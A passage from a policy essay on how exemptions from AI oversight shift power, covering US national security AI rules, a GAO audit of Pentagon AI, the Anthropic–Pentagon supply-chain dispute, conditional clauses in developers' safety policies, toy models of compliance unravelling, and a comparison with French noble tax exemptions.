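The memorandum did order officials to write a governance policy for national security systems within 90 days, and to keep it consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". That policy could restore some of what EPIC says was lost. But the memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so the public may not be able to tell whether it does.

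Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads answer for how their staff use AI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, approves of this. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, he sees more continuity with the Biden policy than change, but says the arrangement only works if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances. The chain of command runs up to the President and does not include outsiders whom the military has harmed. The memorandum also states that it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

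Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets a more specific rule for autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials review many such weapons before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary can waive that review for urgent military need. The June memorandum also ordered an update of this directive within 90 days.

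### What auditors found at the Pentagon

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of military AI. The auditors selected ten projects from more than 300 and surveyed ten officials who worked on them, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. GAO examined whether the teams followed six tenets of responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo, which call for measures such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

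Most of the officials reported at least initial steps towards the tenets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. This may be partly good news, since a team has to look for risks to find them. The projects with no identified risks could be more worrying, unless they were at an early stage, as some of the ten were.

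Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are. If GAO had drawn them at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the share among all projects. The auditors chose the projects, so even that range does not strictly apply. The officials also described their own work, which gave them some reason to make it sound better than it is. The survey still shows that gaps exist, and that someone working on a military AI system may not know whether anyone will monitor it once it is in use.

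GAO's findings about the Pentagon as a whole don't depend on the sample. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its own responsible AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In February the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The division's working council, where different parts of the Pentagon share advice, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of those parts told GAO they had problems during that period that more collaboration could have eased.

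Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets come from a memo and not from a department instruction, although staff understood them to be important. A team that ignored them would therefore not have broken a rule. A civilian agency with a comparable high-impact system must test it, monitor it and stop using it if it fails the minimum practices, whereas much of the equivalent guidance for a weapon that identifies targets is advisory.

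### A supplier's restrictions

Where public rules exempt the military, a supplier's contract may be one of the few outside limits on how the military uses AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In September the Pentagon insisted on permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

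The Pentagon was in effect a customer asking a supplier to waive conditions of sale. It argued that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate military operations. This argument has real force because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and soldiers need to know that the tools they rely on will work. A company could also use a contract to impose restrictions much less sympathetic than Anthropic's.

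Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he accepted the military's authority over operational decisions. He said his two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He also argued that current AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could test that technical claim, and a supplier is well placed to warn a customer about its own product.

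Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, thinks the dispute left open whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful. He would have Congress decide. The Pentagon's appeal to elected government would be more convincing if elected legislators had set the limits. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite, so "all lawful uses" may mean whatever the executive believes the law permits.

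OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful purposes but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI announced a further term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The weapons clause largely repeats the Pentagon's existing limits, so it restricts the Pentagon less than Anthropic's condition would have. OpenAI maintained that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, which would keep the Pentagon from loosening the clause by changing its policy.

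In late February the President ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that officials had traditionally reserved for foreign adversaries. In early March the Pentagon sent formal notices under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that she found the Pentagon was free to pick its vendors but had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government in public. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports two of her reasons for doubting the security argument. Anthropic had no back door into models the government had already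 deployed, and days before Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, he had proposed compelling it to supply its technology, which would have treated the technology as essential.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. They read the statute as depending on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The two courts' views of the risk can be reconciled, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests before delivery and have no access to it afterwards. The absence of a back door therefore doesn't answer the Washington court's concern.

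Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). That fear is plausible, at least for AI suppliers, because leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

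The June memorandum extended the Pentagon's position to the other national security agencies. They must ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year and must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days. This waiver has a time limit, which critics say the Homeland Security directive lacks, but it lets an agency keep a supplier and does not protect the people on whom the agency uses AI.

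### Secrecy, speed and the remaining overseers

Militaries have good reasons for secrecy. If an army published how its target-recognition system performs in fog or against decoys, an enemy would learn how to fool it. Hegseth has also argued for speed, saying in January 2026 that military AI would be a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. The June memorandum adds that rival states use military AI with little regard for human oversight. If that is true, careful states take on a burden that their rivals avoid.

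The argument for speed is strongest when troops urgently need a tool and a review would take months, but speed is a poor reason to leave seven posts in an advisory office empty. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that "responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", since soldiers learn from testing what a system can and cannot do. GAO likewise linked responsible practices to faster adoption. Secrecy is a stronger reason to keep test results from the public than from judges, legislators and auditors who can handle classified material.

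Several such bodies still have some access. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints about intelligence agencies even where the AI Act does not apply, and in 2021 it ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. American courts can intervene when someone knows enough to sue, as Anthropic did, but a person wrongly flagged by a secret system may never find out.

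Inside the US executive branch, inspectors general can audit classified programmes. Homeland Security's AI directive does not apply to the department's inspector general, which probably helps oversight because it keeps the department from setting AI rules for the office that audits it. But these internal bodies depend on the president's tolerance. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. He also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it without a quorum.

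Congress has the widest reach. Its intelligence and armed services committees can demand classified briefings, and a defence law from December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report to them each year on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A Senate report on the same law also led to GAO's review of military AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO, which can only make recommendations, advised the Pentagon to give the working council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

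## How can an exemption shift power?

An exemption affects the actor it frees, those who still have the duty, and the officials who enforce it. Power here means the ability to decide how much risk other people must live with. Economists and political theorists have described several ways an exemption can shift that power from one group to another. None applies in every case, and whether they apply to AI depends on facts such as how much compliance costs and how closely developers compete.

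### Cost advantage

Safety is partly what economists call a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it. A developer that prevents an AI disaster protects its rivals too, because a disaster could turn customers and legislators against the whole industry. But the developer pays the full cost of its precautions and receives only part of the benefit.

Suppose ten developers compete with one another. Each developer that complies with a safety obligation loses 4 units and gives all ten developers, including itself, a benefit of 1 unit each. If all ten comply, each gains 10, loses 4 and nets 6. If one is exempt and stops complying, it gains 9 and loses nothing, while the other nine each gain 9, lose 4 and net 5.

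| Exempt developers | Each exempt developer nets | Each complying developer nets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6 | 60 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 54 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 42 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 36 |
| 7 | 3 | −1 | 18 |
| 10 | 0 | – | 0 |

The exempt developer gains 3, while its rivals together lose 9. It ends up 4 ahead of each rival and can spend that money on chips, researchers or lower prices. If this happens every year, after five years it has earned 45 and each rival 25. The gain from being exempt shrinks as more developers become exempt. Once four are exempt, each nets 6, no more than if everyone complied. Once seven are exempt, those who still comply would be better off with no rule at all.

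These numbers are invented, but compliance can be expensive. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). If that means a fifth more computing for the same work, OpenAI needs 120,000 chips to do what an unmonitored rival can do with 100,000. In September OpenAI also paused training its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", according to its November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*. No law required these precautions. A law that required them of every developer except one would give that developer the same advantage over the others.

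The advantage disappears if the exempt party doesn't compete with the others. A university laboratory that is allowed to skip an audit takes few customers from OpenAI. For a small company, an exemption may only offset the disadvantage of having to cover fixed compliance costs with less revenue. Compliance also sometimes brings in enough business to cover its cost. If hospitals and banks buy only from developers that pass an audit, an exempt developer will probably pay for one anyway. In the example, a developer would comply voluntarily if this brought it more than 3 units of extra business.

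### Lost voice

People who must live under a rule have a reason to make it work. James Madison used this idea in No. 57 of *The Federalist*, a 1788 essay urging Americans to ratify the US Constitution. He argued that members of the House of Representatives would have little reason to pass oppressive laws, because every law would have "its full operation on themselves and their friends". Legislators who have to follow a bad rule notice what is wrong with it and can change it, while exempt legislators hear about the problem only from people who complain, and can ignore them.

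Madison was too optimistic about Congress, which exempted itself from many workplace laws until it passed the Congressional Accountability Act in 1995. His argument is also limited when a rule protects other people, because legislators who find a safety obligation burdensome can either fix it or weaken it for everyone. For example, if limits on facial recognition applied to an intelligence service, ministers would have a reason to make the limits practical, but also to loosen them for the police.

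The economist Albert Hirschman described a related loss in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it ("exit") or complain and try to change it ("voice"). When leaving is easy, those who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation loses its most effective critics. One of his examples was a declining public school, where he described the parents who move their children to private schools as those "most motivated and determined to put up a fight" (quoted in *The Efficacy of Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a blog post that applies his argument to schools in Los Angeles).

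An exemption lets a developer exit a system of oversight that it might otherwise have helped improve. Suppose a regulator requires safety audits and the auditors are slow and incompetent. A large developer with good lawyers and access to ministers could probably force an improvement. If the law exempts that developer, only the smaller ones are left to complain. The audits may get worse, and more developers will then ask for exemptions.

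The evidence for this comes mostly from outside technology. *Disloyalty Is the Norm: How Choice Undermines Voice*, a newsletter from NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, describes a study by Bryan Mann and Annah Rogers that uses Hirschman's framework to analyse how white parents choose schools in Washington, D.C. But parents in one city are a weak guide to how AI companies behave, and an exempt company can keep lobbying, while a family that has left a school usually stops trying to influence it.

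The loss of voice may even help if the people who leave would have used their influence badly. In the American South in the late 1950s and early 1960s, white parents who wanted segregated schools took an interest in vouchers for private ones. In *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario*, Magness asks what would have happened to the public schools if the most racist parents had left. Similarly, a developer that would have spent years trying to abolish safety audits may do less harm if it is exempt from them. Legislators sometimes exempt a powerful group to end its opposition. That can be a reasonable bargain if the group poses little risk, but the frontier developers with the most political influence are likely to have the most capable models too.

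In *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), the economists James Buchanan and Roger Congleton made a broader case for treating everyone alike. They argued that when a majority can give some people special treatment, politics becomes a contest to get it. The example with ten developers illustrates their point. If legislators can only bind everyone or no one, each developer chooses between 6 and 0, so all ten support the obligation. If legislators can grant exemptions, each developer can hope for 9, so developers put effort into getting exempted instead of improving the rule.

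It is hard to decide what counts as equal treatment. Applying the same inspections to a student's small model and a frontier model would ignore the difference in risk. But drafters can also word a rule generally and still aim it at particular people. In the early 1900s, a German tariff gave better terms to cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level that had spent at least a month each year grazing above 800 metres. This favoured Swiss cattle without mentioning Switzerland. Revenue and spending thresholds in an AI law could similarly single out one company, so Buchanan and Congleton's principle works only if someone checks whether a threshold reflects differences in risk.

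### Lost information

When a law exempts a developer from reporting and inspection, officials lose evidence about that developer. They also lose evidence about the technology, which they could have used to write better rules for everyone else. They may then have to ask the exempt developer how its systems work, which gives it influence over rules that only its rivals must follow.

An exemption can sharply reduce the evidence officials have about how often AI systems fail. Suppose a certain failure occurs at random in some fraction of long tasks. If officials see records of 3,000 tasks without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If an exempt developer ran nine-tenths of those tasks, officials see only 300 and can rule out only rates above about 1 in 100 with the same confidence. Even this weaker estimate assumes that the exempt tasks resemble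 the others. If the exemption covers internal use, where developers often try their newest models first, the failure rate among the hidden tasks could be much higher.

Developers also lack information about one another. OpenAI complained in its November statement that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, concedes that Anthropic will often lack the information to tell how careful its competitors are. A developer in this position may assume its rivals are careless and see less reason to be careful itself.

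An exemption does less damage when officials can get the information another way. Under version 3.0 of its policy, for instance, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The reports must cover any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and outside reviewers comment publicly on each report. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive.

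A company can stop providing voluntary information whenever it wants. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026. At least one of these changes strengthened outside scrutiny. According to Anthropic (2026), the April revision let the trust that helps govern the company request external reviews and approve the reviewers. But the company could also loosen its policy in a later revision.

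A safety obligation can discourage honesty. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that under the older policy Anthropic had to take very burdensome precautions, or even pause, once a model reached certain dangerous abilities. This gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. Anthropic gave this as one reason for loosening its promises. The argument was convenient for Anthropic, but it is still a good one, because anyone who faces a heavy burden for reporting bad news has a reason to look less hard for it. Exempting a developer from the burdensome precautions could therefore improve its reports, as long as it still had to report.

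### Unravelling

Some developers may comply only if enough others do. They might think it unfair to carry a burden alone, or fear falling too far behind. In such a group, one exemption can cause many other developers to stop complying.

Suppose again that there are ten developers. The most willing complies whatever the others do. The next complies if at least one other does, the next if at least two others do, and so on up to the most reluctant, which complies only if all nine others do. When all ten comply, every developer's condition is met, so none has a reason to stop.

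Now suppose the law exempts the developer that needs three others, and it stops complying. The most reluctant developer needs nine others to comply, but only eight still do, so it stops too. The developer that needs eight others then has only seven, so it also stops. This continues down to the developer that needs four others and has only three. The three most willing developers keep complying because each still has as many others as it needs. In general, exempting the developer that needs *k* others leaves *k* developers complying.

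| The exempt developer needs | Developers that still comply |
|---|---|
| 9 others (the most reluctant) | 9 |
| 6 others | 6 |
| 3 others | 3 |
| 0 others (the most willing) | 0 |

Exempting the most reluctant developer thus loses only that developer, while exempting the most willing one loses all ten. If the legislature picked a developer at random, 4.5 would still comply on average. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how many others would have to comply before each AI company did. The sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced the idea in 1978 with a similar example about rioters, in which changing one person's willingness turned a riot of a hundred people into a riot of one. A legislature could therefore do the most damage by exempting the developer with the best safety record on the grounds that it needs no supervision.

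The example assumes that the exempt developer stops complying. The most willing developer might well continue, and if it does so publicly, nobody else has a reason to stop. If it continues but the exemption hides its precautions, the others may stop anyway because they cannot see that it is still complying.

The result also depends on having no slack. Suppose two developers comply unconditionally and the other eight comply only if at least one, two, and so on up to eight others do, respectively. Exempting any one developer then means only that developer stops complying, but exempting both unconditional developers still means all ten stop.

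Enforcement can prevent unravelling altogether. In the earlier example, a developer that breaks the rule saves 4 units but loses the 1 unit of benefit its own compliance would have brought it, for a net gain of 3. An expected penalty above 3 makes compliance worthwhile whatever others do. If the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine must exceed 12. Unravelling therefore mainly threatens voluntary frameworks and laws that officials seldom enforce.

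The two leading developers' policies contain conditions of this kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research. Under section 4.3, OpenAI may lower those safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

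Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it lets the least careful one determine how far OpenAI may go. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous model is available, a second may add little risk, and a third may add little to the first two. If several developers reasoned this way, each could be right about its own model while the combined risk became large. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin.

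Anthropic's policy used to read more like an unconditional promise. The summary of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not match them. He concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had firmly committed to pausing alone.

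Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. Without that lead, it promises to delay only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong safety argument, and then only until its own precautions match theirs. If just one competitor adopts a better precaution at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

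Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't depend on other companies when it is ahead, but otherwise it depends on all its serious competitors taking strong precautions. A law that exempted one of those competitors could therefore release Anthropic from the promise when it isn't ahead, unless that competitor took strong precautions anyway. Anthropic's promises to publish risk reports and maintain its existing protections don't depend on competitors. A revision in April added that the company remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

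Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which all members of a group would gain by acting together but each does badly by acting alone. It argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The argument is plausible, but any developer could use it to excuse almost any relaxation, and Anthropic itself decides whether its competitors have been careful enough.

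### Entrenchment

An exemption can also give its holder the money to defend it. In the cost example, the exempt developer is 3 units better off than if everyone complied, so it could spend up to 3 to keep its exemption without ending up worse off. Each of the other nine loses only 1. If a campaign to end the exemption costs 5, they could afford it together, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the others paid.

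The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. The public is in the weakest position because an exempt model may raise the risk to each of millions of people only slightly, so few of them will lobby against the exemption.

An exemption becomes harder to remove over time, as the economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975). When a privilege raises the value of a business, later buyers pay more for the business, so they earn only an ordinary return and would lose money if the state took the privilege away. Investors who bought shares in an AI company expecting that it would never need an audit could sincerely complain that a new audit requirement was unfair. Exemptions can survive for centuries in this way,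 as the French nobility's tax exemptions did.

An exemption is less likely to become entrenched when those it harms are few, rich and well organised. Frontier developers fit this description better than most groups. In its November statement, OpenAI called for shared standards so that more careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. It has the motive and the money to campaign against a rival's exemption, but it may campaign less hard against one that harms only the public. An exemption that ends on a fixed date is also harder to entrench, because its holder must persuade the legislature to renew it rather than just block a repeal.

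### When a developer acts without being forced

Olson also described a group that needs no compulsion because one member values the common benefit enough to pay for it alone. Suppose one of the ten developers is so large that an industry-wide disaster would cost it far more than the others, so its own compliance is worth 5 to it instead of 1. It would comply at a cost of 4 without any obligation, and the other nine would each get 1 for free. Exempting this developer would not make it less careful.

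In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a similar argument about his company's strategy. He says a careful company can start a "race to the top" by publishing its safety methods for others to adopt and using its good practices to attract employees whom its rivals also want. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. By his own account, which he has an interest in believing, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this.

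Both leading companies have recently taken costly precautions that no rival had to match. OpenAI paused training in September. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). These decisions are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the cost argument, that no developer takes any precaution unless the law forces everyone to. They are weaker evidence of how developers behave in ordinary times, because both companies acted after a series of alarming incidents and under political pressure.

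Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this acceleration his main objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's example draws others into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers this a poor bargain because even the best safety practices are still badly inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. If he is right, a large developer can provide some of the common good while adding to the danger that made it necessary.

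Olson expected a large member to provide less than the group needs. In the example, a further precaution with the same benefits would be worth 5 to the large developer and 1 to each of the other nine, or 14 in total. If it cost 8, the ten developers together would gain from it, but the large one would not pay for it alone. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, although agreement could be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Since both companies' pauses were voluntary, each can decide when it has done enough to resume.

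## Did tax exemption cost the French nobility its control over the crown?

In the fourteenth century, French kings who needed money for a war usually asked an assembly in which nobles had a large say. By 1700 the king taxed his subjects without asking them, and most nobles were still exempt from his oldest direct tax. In *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789* (1856), better known as *The Old Regime and the Revolution*, Alexis de Tocqueville argued that the nobles had lost their say over taxation by letting the crown tax everyone else. Later historians have supported part of his account, but have found that nobles paid more tax than he implied and that the crown may have escaped control for other reasons.

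### Tocqueville's argument

The assembly was the Estates General, made up of deputies of the clergy, the nobility and the commoners. Tocqueville begins with the maxim "no tax without the consent of the taxed", which was as familiar in fourteenth-century France as in England. Most taxes the estates granted in that century fell on all three orders. Some were taxes on goods, which every buyer paid. Others took a share of a year's income, such as a tenth, from nobles and priests as well as townspeople. The taille, a direct tax, already spared nobles because they owed the king unpaid military service, but it was then mainly a tax that lords collected from their own people.

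The crown's opportunity came during the Hundred Years' War. The English captured King John II in 1356, and his grandson Charles VI later went mad. Charles VII, who became king in 1422, needed an army to drive out the English and disperse the bands of soldiers plundering the countryside. After the estates met at Orléans in 1439, he collected the taille every year without seeking their consent again. The great lords agreed, partly because he promised them pensions. Tocqueville thought the king deliberately chose a tax from which the nobles were exempt, because they were strong enough to defeat a new tax on themselves.

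A king with a permanent tax had less need of an assembly. Royal taxes rose from about 1.8 million francs a year at Charles VII's death in 1461 to about 4.7 million at his son's death in 1483. The next year the Estates General granted the taille for only two years and asked to meet again before the grant ran out, but the crown kept collecting the tax without calling them. They met several times during the religious wars of the later sixteenth century and again in 1614–15, but no king called them after that until 1789.

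Since kings wanted to avoid both the estates and a quarrel with the nobility, they took money from the people least able to refuse. Tocqueville repeats a story that Cardinal Mazarin, the chief minister in the mid-seventeenth century, planned a tax on the grandest houses in Paris. When the owners objected, he added the five million livres he needed to the taille. The crown also sold public offices, many of which exempted the buyer from taxes. These sales raised money immediately but left fewer people to pay the taille later. An inquiry in 1664 found that buyers had put almost 500 million livres into such offices.

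These privileges separated people who might have resisted the king together. Tocqueville gives the example of *franc-fief*, a tax on commoners who owned noble land. By the eighteenth century it took a year's income from the land every twenty years, or about 5% of that income on average. Nobles would have welcomed its abolition, because it discouraged commoners from buying their estates, but the treasury needed the money. The nobles' own privileges were not secure either. Louis XIV annulled every title of nobility acquired in the previous 92 years, including many he had granted himself, and made the holders pay to keep them.

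### The taxes that nobles did pay

Tocqueville's argument is stronger for the taille than for the taxes that came later. In 1695 Louis XIV introduced the capitation, which sorted the whole population into 22 classes and charged each a different amount. The *dixième* of 1710 was supposed to take a tenth of income, and the *vingtième*, which replaced it in 1749, a twentieth. All three taxes applied to nobles, but officials often failed to assess these taxes properly because it was easier to add a column to the taille rolls, which left nobles out. From 1771 a new finance minister had the *vingtième* rolls checked, and landowners' bills rose considerably.

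Chanel (2015), in *Taxation as a Cause of the French Revolution*, quotes an estimate that nobles paid an average of 10 to 12% of their income in direct taxes. Estimates for peasants include 10 to 15% of farm revenue and, in the Auvergne, 12 to 22%. Peasants also paid a tithe to the church and dues to their lords, so their total burden was heavier, but the gap in royal taxes was smaller than the word "exempt" suggests. The taille brought in about 45% of direct taxes by the time of the Revolution, and direct taxes made up a little over half of tax revenue for much of the preceding century. Nobles were therefore exempt from a tax that raised roughly a quarter of the crown's tax revenue.

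The historian Michael Kwass argues in *Privilege and the Politics of Taxation in Eighteenth-Century France* that the crown succeeded in taxing the privileged and that disputes over these taxes helped create a revolutionary political culture, according to Potter's (2001) review of the book. His argument weakens the familiar claim that untaxed nobles bankrupted the monarchy, but it weakens Tocqueville's claim about control less. Louis XIV created the capitation without consulting a national assembly, so the nobles who had accepted an exemption in place of consent had no Estates General in which to refuse it.

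In 1787, with the state close to bankruptcy, the finance minister, Calonne, proposed a permanent land tax on every landowner. He put it to an Assembly of Notables, 144 dignitaries chosen by the king, most of them nobles. Many accepted that the privileged should pay, but they objected to a tax with no fixed total and asked to see the accounts. Some said that only the Estates General could approve it. The king dismissed Calonne in April. The Parlement of Paris, a court whose noble judges had to register royal edicts, then opposed a revised land tax and also called for the Estates General. The crown withdrew the tax in September and in 1788 summoned the Estates General for 1789. By then, in most of their official lists of grievances, the nobles offered to give up their tax privileges and asked for regular assemblies with power over taxation.

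This sequence fits the idea that a group that pays no tax has less reason to defend the assembly that grants taxes. Many nobles wanted the Estates General back once they expected a much larger tax bill. Their motives are uncertain, since demanding consent was also a respectable way to delay paying. The judges' success also shows that the nobility had kept some influence over the crown. Nobles could obstruct a royal tax for months, although they had no regular way to decide how the king spent the money.

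### Taxed landowners in England

Tocqueville wrote that the English aristocracy had accepted "the heaviest public burdens" to keep control of government, and that only the poor were exempt. Parliament did keep control of grants of money to the crown, and it met every year after 1688. Landowners paid a land tax from 1694 to 1798, at rates of 5 to 20%, according to O'Brien's *Fiscal Exceptionalism* (2001). Exemptions of every kind cost the state only a small share of its revenue.

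| | France | England (Great Britain from 1707) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct taxes on nobles or great landowners | Mostly exempt from the taille; other direct taxes took about 10–12% of income before the Revolution | Land tax of 5–20%, on valuations that hardly changed |
| Share of tax revenue from indirect taxes | Almost half, 1662–1773 | About three-quarters in the century after 1713 |
| Main collectors of indirect taxes | Private contractors | State departments, from the 1680s |
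| National assembly | None between 1615 and 1789 | Met every year after 1688 |

But Tocqueville exaggerated how much of the tax burden English landowners carried. Most British revenue came from indirect taxes on goods such as beer, salt, soap and coal, which poor families bought too. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2016) cautions that heavy reliance on indirect taxes does not prove a system was unusually hard on the poor, because some of these taxes fell on luxuries. The land tax was also lighter than its official rates, since local landowners controlled the assessments. For example, if an estate worth £1,000 a year in the 1690s brought in £2,000 a century later but kept its old valuation, the top rate of 20% would cost its owner £200, or 10% of actual income. The average French noble may have paid direct taxes at a similar rate.

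Consent did not keep taxes low either. In a 1976 comparison of the two countries, the historians Peter Mathias and Patrick O'Brien estimated that taxes took a larger share of income in Britain than in France for most of the eighteenth century. O'Brien later calculated that British tax receipts rose about fifteenfold between 1688 and 1815, while national output roughly tripled. Parliament did give English landowners a say in what the money was for and who else paid it. They used this partly to reduce their own taxes, by supporting indirect taxes and resisting accurate assessments of their wealth.

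O'Brien is sceptical even about Parliament's control. He finds that it almost never refused or reduced a request for money, especially in wartime, and that the king's ministers effectively ran the system. This counts against the idea that the Commons constantly restrained the crown. However, a parliament can have influence without refusing anything, because ministers may ask only for what they expect it to grant. Unlike a French king, an English king still needed a parliamentary majority for a new tax.

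### Which came first?

Tocqueville assumed that the French nobility could have controlled the crown if it had not accepted the tax exemption. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, agrees that untaxed nobles had little reason to support an assembly, but argues that the English crown was strong before Parliament existed. It could compel great lords to attend and to pay, which gave them a reason to organise and limit what it took. King John had been extracting extraordinary sums for almost two decades when his barons forced him to accept Magna Carta in 1215.

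She cites an estimate that in the 1290s England could match France in soldiers and money with less than a fifth of France's population. French kings had less power over their nobles, so they negotiated with towns and provinces that could refuse to cooperate. On this view, the French nobility's tax exemption resulted from royal weakness as well as being a cause of later royal power.

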